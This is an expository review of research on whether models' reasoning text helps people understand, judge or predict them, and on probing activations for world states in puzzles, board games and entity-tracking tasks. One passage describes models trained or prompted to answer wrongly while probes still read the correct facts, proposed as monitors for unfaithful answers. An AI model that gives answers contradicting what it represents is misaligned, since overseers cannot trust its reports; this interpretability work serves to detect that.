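The 21.7% may well be too high. GPT-4o labelled each paper from at most 12,000 characters of its text, mainly the abstract, the opening, the conclusion and the sentences around words such as "interpretable". A person labelled 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels were within one level of each other 80% of the time. But the person gave a lower label to 10 papers that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so the person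 disagreed with nearly half of those placements. Most of the disputed papers used reasoning text inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, without claiming that it explained anything. Such a method can work even if the text doesn't describe the model's computation.

The sample also covers only papers about chain of thought. In a separate set of 276 papers whose main goal was interpretability, 20 used reasoning text for interpretation and 165 didn't involve it.

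### Finding the step that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning led to a later one. A reader who understands how the model used its reasoning should be able to do this.

They first had to establish which sentences really influenced which. Let $q$ be the problem and $s_t$ the target sentence. They deleted one earlier sentence $s_c$, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again. The deleted sentence influenced the target if

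$$\text{next}(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx \text{next}(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

where "next" is the sentence that the model writes after a given text, and $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. The sentence just before the target was never a candidate, because a model that loses its latest sentence may simply write it again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were. Levy and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between.

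DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 primary-school word problems, and the researchers made 50 questions from the models' reasoning. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin without the influential sentence. Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions and could earn a bonus for a high score.

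In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. Its reasoning, slightly shortened, begins:

1. Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right? (option A)
2. He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 m. (option B)
3. I need the total metres for the week.
4. Hmm, let me break this down step by step. (option C)
5. First, let's understand the components. (option D)
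6. He does 3 sprints per session, 3 times a week.

The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the influential sentence, the model would have begun with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Someone looking for the source of the 60 meters would choose B, but the correct answer is C. Deleting B changes nothing, presumably because the figure is still in the problem itself.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. A scientific or technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 questions, at least half the participants gave the same answer. That answer was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text, which would be 10 of the 25.

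The average combines very different scores for the two models: participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's. They did noticeably better than chance on DeepSeek-R1 and worse than chance on Qwen3, where something in the text must have led them to wrong options. With so few questions per model, the difference may reflect the particular questions more than the models.

The task is a rather narrow test of useful understanding because it covers what determines the next sentence, not the answer. Both versions of the target in James's problem could lead to 540 metres, and someone who chose B could still follow the solution and check it. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses any fact that appears twice, such as the length of a sprint. Because the model always picks its most probable token, a tiny shift in probability can produce a different sentence.

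Two other questions suggest where readers go wrong. In one, DeepSeek-R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this to the step that calculated the discounted price, but the sentence that influenced it was the opening "Okay, let's see". Without that sentence, the model went straight to its conclusion. In the other question, most participants correctly traced a calculation of 25% of 16 to the sentence where the model got 16. People may be able to tell where a number came from but not what makes a model stop and check its work.

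Readers also disagree with one another. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Ratings of reasoning text

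Many studies ask readers for their opinion of a text, which is easier than testing what they learned from it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text for questions about which facts were true of a person at the same time. They trained four small models on each kind. They also showed each kind to a separate group of 25 people, who rated it from 1 to 5.

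| Reasoning text | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini's summary of it | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini's explanation, written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Correct steps, written by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages.) Training on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, yet people found this text the hardest to follow. The program's steps got the best ratings for interpretability but were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the text that helps a model. Their results fit that advice, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also tends to be wordy, and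 length alone might make a text tiring to read.

The ratings don't show whether anyone understood the model. The program's steps scored 4.86 for helping people see "why the model acted or concluded the way it did". But the program wrote them by picking out the relevant facts, so they couldn't be a record of any language model's computation, and people were rating what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

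Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found much the same when they asked people whether a text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes in 56.5% of cases for DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning, and in 83% for arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to defend the answer.

### Judging and correcting answers

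Reasoning text might still help people catch mistakes, even if it gives them little insight into the model. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong.

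| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but not for the model's reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers and did not change acceptance of incorrect ones. Overall, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly when they saw the reasoning and 53.8% when they saw only the answer. With about 200 judgments per group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

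In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a format for readers. The model divides its solution into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, its premises and a partial result. Readers can click on a step to see which others it depends on, or correct a single step and have the model redo the rest. Eighty people used either this format or ordinary reasoning text to check four maths solutions by Llama3.3-70B, two of which were wrong.

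| Measure | New format | Ordinary reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Rated ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Rated usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected, among people who spotted any | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format higher by a statistically significant margin, but their performance in judging and correcting answers did not differ significantly. The raw figures favour ordinary reasoning, with 24 of its 43 readers recognising a wrong answer at least once, compared with 13 of the 37 people who used the new format. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the new texts were about three times as long.

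Lim and colleagues also found that people's preferences didn't match their performance. Of the six formats in the study, the most popular was one that states a plan and then carries it out. When a solution contained a planted error, people located it 57.1% of the time in this format and 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions in the plan format, compared with 7.7% in the plain format. Each person judged each format only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in locating errors is large.

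Reading the reasoning can also make people defer to a model when they know better. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI, and the researchers told them that they had relevant information the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that higher trust was associated with finding fewer errors.

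### Predicting what the model will do

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is whether they can predict its behaviour, which none of these tasks required. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes/no questions, before and after reading its explanation of its original answer.

After people read the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. The gain in confidence is large, but some of it may come from considering the same question twice. Accuracy rose most when the new question added background facts, from 76% to 82%. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, people did worse than a coin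 toss both before reading the explanation (36%) and after (40%).

The volunteers also wrote down how they made their predictions. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. It could mislead them when it contained a persuasive detail that was unrelated to the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

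The same study used language models in place of human readers, and the models seemed to benefit far more from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to make a prediction, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, so results from models may not apply to people.

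Most of the other evidence comes from models standing in for human readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every model it evaluated gave self-explanations that helped a predictor model, and that models have access to some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a stand-in can succeed without using the explanation, and such success reveals little about the explanation's value.

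Open-ended tasks are harder to test because there is no single answer to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) treats the reader's prediction as a set of possible outputs and checks whether the real output is among them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had stand-ins predict specific yes/no facts about the output in cases where a model had made a mistake or behaved unusually. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models helped none of its five stand-ins. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better helped the weaker stand-ins but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

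## Probing for the situation a text describes

People who read a model's text often misjudge what the model did with it. Researchers can also test whether the model's activations contain the facts a reader would take from the text, such as which box a peach is in. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts such a fact from an activation.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher has several thousand puzzles in which the peach starts in Box 1 and may move to Box 0. Training a probe takes four steps:

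1. Run the model on each puzzle and save one activation $h$, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 20.
2. Label each activation with a fact about the boxes, here whether the peach ends up in Box 0 or Box 1.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation, without changing the model.
4. Test the classifier on puzzles it did not see in training.

A linear probe computes

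$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of numbers for each possible label and $b$ has one number for each. As an invented example, let the activation have only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$. If the row for Box 0 is $(1, 0)$, the row for Box 1 is $(0, 2)$ and $b = (-1, 1)$, the scores are 2 and 3. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.27 for Box 0 and 0.73 for Box 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable.

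A high accuracy can mean very little. Say that the peach stays in Box 1 in 900 of 1,000 test puzzles.

| Where the peach ends up | Puzzles | Probe correct | Always guessing Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 900 | 880 | 900 |
| Box 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 900 |

The probe is right 92% of the time, but a rule that ignores the activation and always guesses the same box is right 90% of the time. In the interesting case, where the peach moved, the probe is wrong more often than right. Averaging the success rates for the two boxes gives 69% for the probe and 50% for the constant guess, so the activation contains some useful information, though far less than one might infer from the 92%. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem in their own probes by giving rare labels more weight in training.

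### Information and its form

There is a limit to what any probe can show. Let $w$ be the situation that a text describes, $x$ the text and $h$ an activation. A fixed model computes $h$ from $x$ and nothing else, so

$$I(w; h) \le I(w; x).$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. The activation therefore has no more information about the boxes than the text does. In these puzzles the text determines the answer, so a good enough program could predict every label from the tokens alone.

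The inequality also covers facts that the text doesn't state. The overview *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of geographic space in Llama-2. A sentence about Paris need not mention the city's latitude, but a lookup table could supply it from the name.

The model can change the form of the information, much as an index makes a fact in a book quicker to find without adding any information. Attention heads and feedforward networks begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a fact that a linear probe can read is also one that the next layer could easily read. A successful linear probe shows that the model has put the fact into a convenient form, but not that the model goes on to use it. The more powerful the probe, the less its success reveals about the model, because the probe may be computing the answer itself.

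### Standard controls

Researchers use several controls to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the model.

| Control | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Probes the same network with random weights | The accuracy is about the same |
| Text-only baseline | Predicts the label from the words, by a simple rule or from their embeddings | The accuracy is about the same |
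| Control task | Trains the probe on labels of the same kind that have nothing to do with the meaning | The probe learns these labels too |
| Erasure | Removes the probed direction and lets the model continue | The model's output stays the same |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random weights preserve some information about the tokens, so a probe on that network can do better than chance. For a control task, a researcher could label each fruit by a coin toss and train the probe to predict these random labels. A probe that succeeds has only memorised which activations go with which fruit, and may have done something similar with the real labels.

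*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) identifies a related risk. Two accounts of how the training text was produced may fit the text equally well but differ on some hidden fact. The text then gave the model no basis for distinguishing them, and a probe that predicts one account's version of the fact may have learned it from the labels used to train the probe.

Erasure tests whether the model uses the fact. With two labels, let $d$ be the difference between the two rows of $W$. The researcher replaces the activation with

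$$h' = h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\, d,$$

after which the probe gives the same answer for every text. If the model still answers the puzzles as before, it did not need what the probe was reading at that point. It may still have had the fact in another direction or at another token. A change in the output is not conclusive either, since the same direction may serve some other purpose. It is more convincing to edit the activation so that it represents a different fact, and check that the output changes to match.

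### Beakers and text games

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early study that probed for changing situations. It used two small models, BART and T5. In the part of these models that processes the input, every position can draw on later text as well as earlier text, unlike in the models behind today's chat assistants.

One of their datasets, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from the game TextWorld. After training the models to continue such texts, they probed for the final situation. For a beaker, the probe used the activations at the words describing its *initial* contents. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct in every detail.

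| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, single beakers | TextWorld, single objects or pairs | TextWorld, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's activations | 75.0 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5's activations | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| An untrained network's activations | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

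The probe's 75% accuracy on beakers is weaker evidence of tracking than it looks, because most beakers never changed and the untrained network scores only ten points lower. BART's results on the beakers whose contents had changed are more persuasive. The probe was right about 55% of them, while the rule that nothing changes gets them all wrong. The TextWorld results for whole situations are also far above every baseline.

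Li, Nye and Andreas also tried to read each fact from words about a different object, which works much like a control task. Probes that used the description of one beaker to predict the contents of another did barely better than always guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, however, reading the state of an object such as a chest from mentions of another, such as a key, lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points, so the facts about an object there were not stored only with its name.

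They then edited the activations. Two texts had the same beginning, but the first beaker was emptied at the end of one and the second beaker at the end of the other. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the vectors at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If the vectors represent the contents of the beakers, the model should then continue as though both were empty. T5 did so in 75.4% of its continuations, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART did so in 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

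These edits show that the vectors influence what the model writes, but because the swap replaced everything in the vectors, they don't show that the model uses the particular direction the probe reads. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the model's mistakes come from errors in its representation of the situation.

### When predictions show less than probes

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) reports a much less favourable result for the same Alchemy setup, based on the model's own predictions. A model that tracks the beakers should rank possible instructions above impossible ones, such as draining an empty beaker. In each of 100 test cases, BART ranked 100 candidate sentences, some possible and some not. The top-ranked sentence was possible in 48 cases. Picking at random would give about 46, with a standard deviation of almost 5.

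A probe could recover the contents of three quarters of the beakers from a model that picked the correct next sentence no more often than chance. Toshniwal concludes that if the model had learned the situation, it had most likely not learned to use it for prediction.

This seems to conflict with the editing results, in which the model mostly avoided the emptied beakers. The unedited models did so too, in more than 90% of their continuations for the first text. But avoiding a beaker that the latest sentence emptied is fairly easy, while Toshniwal's ranking may depend on the exact contents of several beakers after several steps. The edits also used a model trained on simpler, computer-generated instructions, and the probe could recover 88% of beakers from that model. It seems likely that BART used some facts about the beakers in some situations, and that the probe's average accuracy was a poor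 guide to which ones.

BART's predictions improved when Toshniwal trained it to write out the contents of the beakers as well as the next instruction. Its top choice of instruction was then possible in 70 cases, and in 74 for a variant that sometimes wrote the contents just before the instruction.

### Othello and a badly chosen label

Board games make cleaner tests, because the rules and the moves played determine the position exactly. In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The model never received a board or the rules, yet its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, since a model trained without a quarter of all possible games did almost as well on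 the full range.

For each square, a probe predicted whether it was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Lowest error, trained model | Lowest error, untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| With one non-linear layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

On the untrained model, the non-linear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one, so the non-linear probe was not simply working out the board from scrambled moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

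The conclusion about form depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and found that a linear probe could recover these labels. *From Tokens to States* reports that the probe was over 99% accurate.

Linear probes for black and white failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when it is Black's turn and $-1$ when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = +1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce that product, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if both numbers are perfectly readable. The model plays for both sides and can do so without encoding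 the colours themselves. A researcher who tried only the linear probe for black and white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board at all.

Evidence also suggests that the model uses its internal representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations over several layers until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They report that these edits can control which moves the model predicts as legal. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg steered the model just by adding and subtracting vectors.

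### Chess models that ignore a correct board

The results for chess are more troubling. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on different collections of games and with different training goals. The models with the most training data played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games.

They then had each model play against an opponent that chose only legal moves, aiming to provoke an illegal reply. This opponent succeeded in 97% to 99% of games against the models trained on ten million random games. Another opponent chose the moves that made the board decoded by the probe as inaccurate as possible, which should have worked well if the model relied on that board. Against one of those models, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

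In most of these failures, the probe decoded enough of the board correctly to rule out the illegal move. For the models trained on the most data, the illegal move would have been legal on the decoded board in only 2% to 19% of cases. (The paper's main text gives this figure the opposite meaning, but its conclusion fits only this reading.) Training a model to predict the board along with the next move made almost no difference to how easily an opponent could provoke an illegal move.

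Balogh and Jelasity also found that the direction in the final vector that would most improve the probe's reading was almost perpendicular to the one that would most improve the next move. From this and their other results, they conclude that the board states have no causal role in most of their models.

That is too broad, because their probes read only the last layer, where a transformer is about to produce its output and may no longer need the board. A model could use the board in layer 6, choose a move and leave an unused copy of the board in the final vector. The Othello edits began in earlier layers. The chess results do show that a linear probe can read a correct board from a vector that gives an illegal next move, as Toshniwal found in another setting. *Tracking World States with Language Models* uses no probes and judges whether a model has kept track of a chess game from the legal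 moves available in the positions the model predicts.

### Combining words into facts

Using a separate probe for every possible fact soon becomes impractical. With 60 names and 60 countries, there are 3,600 possible facts about who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead read single words from the activations and then work out which belong together.

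They build on a finding by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. Take the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The activations at a name and at the matching job contain a part for the word itself and a part that marks which pair it belongs to:

$$h_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{job}} = g(\text{job}) + c_k.$$

Here $k$ is 1 for Greg and the nurse, and 2 for Laura and the physicist. Swapping $b_1$ and $b_2$ makes the model answer as if Greg were the physicist.

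To find where these markers are, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt moved both names' markers to their midpoint, and did the same for the attributes. The model then matched names with attributes only at chance level. They calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute would together restore the right answer, and fifty of the 5,120 directions were enough. Swapping two names' activations within those directions swapped the answers about them. This also worked in texts about three people, although the calculation had used only texts about two.

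The complete method finds the names, countries, foods and jobs in a text, then pairs each country, food or job with the name whose marker matches best. They trained it on template sentences about two people and tested it on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. The table compares its output with the model's answers when asked directly. Each score is the number of correct facts divided by the number of different facts in the output and the true list combined. If six facts are true and the output contains five of them plus one wrong one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

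| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly about them | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Replacing the 50 directions with random ones lowered the score on template sentences to 0.33, so the pairing depends on the markers.

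In the last two rows, the model gave wrong answers, but probes could still read the correct facts from its internal state. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt infer that models often represent their input faithfully and then answer unfaithfully, and suggest using such probes as monitors. In a test with stereotypically male and female jobs, the probes were also biased, though less than the answers, so some of the bias had already affected how the model paired people with jobs.

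A second, unaltered model could also serve as a monitor, since the stories still state every fact and it could read them to detect wrong answers. The probes add evidence that the altered model's wrong answers didn't come from a failure to take in the text. This evidence is limited to a small set of names and attributes. With three people, the markers no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third, and none of the texts described a change in the situation.

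### A decoder that did the tracking itself

Newer work has again studied changing situations, this time with larger models. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories from bAbI, a set of artificial reading tasks. In these stories, four people carry three objects between six rooms. The shorter stories average about 22 sentences and the longer ones about 74. After every sentence, a probe predicted each object's location from Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the full stop.

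A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time and never got a whole story right. Liu then built a more elaborate decoder, which predicts where each person is and who holds each object, and takes into account how these facts change from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule does the rest. If $P_{i,t}$ is the location of person $i$ after sentence $t$ and $H_t$ is the holder of an object, the object's location is

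$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,\,t} & \text{if someone holds it,} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does.} \end{cases}$$

This decoder was right 98.1% of the time and got 82.8% of the stories entirely right. On four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, it scored between 97.2% and 98.7%.

Liu also ran a text-only baseline, giving the same decoder only the embeddings of the words in the current sentence, before the model had processed them. It scored 98.5%. The decoder needs only the event in each sentence, such as "Mary picked up the football" or "Mary went to the garden", and can itself combine these events to place the football in the garden. Liu acknowledges that the high accuracy doesn't show that the language model tracks anything.

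This also casts doubt on an older comparison. In Alchemy, the linear probe recovered 7.6% of whole situations from BART, while a decoder trained by Li, Nye and Andreas recovered 53.5%. They suggest that BART stores some of the facts in a non-linear form. Their decoder scored 0% with a randomly initialised network, which is some reassurance, but a random network may scramble the words too badly for any decoder to recover the situation. Running the decoder on BART's input embeddings would be a better test.

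Liu's linear probe is a fairer test of the model, and its low score is worth taking seriously, but the probe covers only one layer and the end of each sentence. A model might leave the facts spread over earlier tokens and combine them only when a question requires it, as Tang and colleagues' probes suggest Llama-3.1-70B does in the boxes task.

### What to infer from a probe

A linear probe that clearly beats an untrained network and a text-only baseline supports the claim that the fact is present at one place in the model, in a form that a later layer could read. It is reasonable to add that training produced this form. Showing that the model answered "peach" *because* the activation represents the peach in Box 1 requires editing that representation and seeing the answer change as predicted. The Othello studies did this for the board, and Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did it for pairs of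 words, but Liu ran no such test.

A failed probe shows only that this type of classifier could not read the fact from that layer and token under the chosen labels. The Othello results show how much a probe's success can depend on the labels alone. The evidence that a model does not represent the fact is stronger if non-linear probes, other positions and other ways of describing the situation also fail, particularly if the same probe succeeds on a model known to represent the fact. Even then, the model may answer correctly without representing the whole situation, by looking up only the sentences relevant to the question.

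## How models follow changes described in their input

In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced the boxes task, in which a model reads about objects being moved and has to work out where each one ends up. The text contains all the information needed. The puzzle with the apple and the peach is a shortened version of this task. A full puzzle describes seven boxes and then up to 12 changes to their contents. The table tracks three of the boxes in a puzzle from Tang and colleagues, the way a person would by updating a list after every sentence.

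| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The puzzle ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the reader can take the answer from the list.

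A model can answer a question about an unchanged box by copying the box's original description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore reports results by the number of changes to the box. Llama 7B got 97.9% of the unchanged boxes right but only 4.3% of the changed ones. The best model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. Extra training on code usually helped, perhaps because code requires a model to follow the values of variables. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit.

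### Whether the model keeps a list

Tang and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how a model reaches its answer. The first two concern what happens as the model processes the text, and the other two what happens across the layers at the final "the". The team trained linear probes on the residual stream at that token, one for each of the 100 objects that can appear in a puzzle. The accuracies below are for CodeLlama-13B and count only objects that the puzzle mentions.

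| Hypothesis | What the probes should find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The model updates all the boxes as it reads | The location of every object | Below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12) |
| H2: It gathers the facts about one box once the question names that box | Whether each object is in the queried box | Near 0.9 (chance is about 0.5) |
| H3: At the last token, it applies the changes in order, layer by layer | Earlier contents of the queried box in earlier layers, final contents in later ones | No such order |
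| H4: At the last token, it combines the changes in parallel | Earlier contents in the same layers as the final contents, but less clearly | Matches |

The results favour H2 and H4, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The model seems to look back through the text for the relevant sentences once it reaches the question, rather than keep a running list as it reads.

The score of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most of the objects in a puzzle are not in the queried box. When the probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57% of the time, and they found 63% of the objects in the box.

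The results for H1 were no better when Tang and colleagues tried the full stop after the last change, where a complete list should still be available. This weakens one possible explanation for the low score at the final "the", which is that the model had already processed the question and dropped what it no longer needed. They then looked for partial lists at the box numbers inside each sentence about a change. Only 13% of the objects that the probes placed in a box were really in it for CodeLlama-13B, and 15% for Llama-3.1-70B. These last probes read only the top layer, so they could have missed a list in a middle layer.

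### Four groups of attention heads

If the model looks facts up at the end, some attention heads must bring the right object to the last token. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found such heads in Llama-7B, using puzzles without any changes. Their method, path patching, is a narrower kind of activation patching. It replaces what one component sends to one particular destination, and everything else that reads from the component still gets the original. The search goes backwards from the output:

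1. Run the model on a puzzle and record the probability of the correct object, $p_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Run it on a second puzzle with other objects, box labels and a different question, and save the activations.
3. Run the first puzzle again, but replace what one head sends directly to the output with the saved version. Call the new probability $p_{\text{patch}}$.
4. Score the head by $(p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}) / p_{\text{orig}}$. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.22, the score is −0.6.
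5. Keep the heads with the most negative scores, then repeat the search with those heads as the destination.

This produced four groups, which the researchers labelled A to D in the order they found them. Information flows in the reverse order, from D to A. The table shows what each group does with "The peach is in Box 1" when the question is about Box 1.

| Group | Where it works | What it does |
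|---|---|---|
| D | At the "1" in the description | Collects the peach's place in the order of the text |
| C | At the "1" in the question | Looks back to the earlier "1" and copies that place |
| B | At the final "the" | Fetches the place from the "1" in the question |
| A | At the final "the", in later layers | Uses the place to attend to "peach" and raises its score |

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the circuit to 72 heads and replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average. Llama-7B still answered 66% of the puzzles correctly, the same as with all its heads. With random sets of 72 heads, it got almost none right. The test left all the feedforward networks running, so it shows how information moves through the model but not every way the model changes it.

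Tang and colleagues repeated the search in CodeLlama-13B for objects that arrive later, as the watch does. They found the same scheme. Many of the heads in Groups A and B were the same, but most of those in Groups C and D were different.

Tang and colleagues also checked that the heads pass along an object's place in the text and not the object itself. In puzzle A, Box 1 holds the apple, which is the first object described, and the photo, which is the second object added. In puzzle B, which uses different objects, Box 1 holds the second object described and the first one added. They copied the activation at the final "the" in the middle layers from puzzle B into puzzle A. The model then tended to predict the jade and the map, which are the second object described and the first one added in puzzle A. Neither is in Box 1 in puzzle A, and neither appears in puzzle B.

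### Markers, pointers and addresses

The markers that Feng and Steinhardt found on names and their attributes do a similar job. They measured the markers' effect in LLaMA-30B using short texts about which of two people lives in which country. Swapping the markers of the two countries reduced the model's accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Swapping the markers of the people as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors in place of the markers had almost no effect.

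Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information in the activations, as if the two names had swapped places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. This seems to contradict the finding that heads pass along a place in the text, but both results can hold if the model assigns each marker by order of mention and afterwards only compares markers. They found one question-answering task in which the model doesn't use these markers, so the mechanism is common but not universal.

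Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call a "lookback" in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model makes two copies of a marker. It places one copy, the address, beside information that may be useful later (the payload). It moves the other copy, the pointer, to the token where that information is needed. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to that token.

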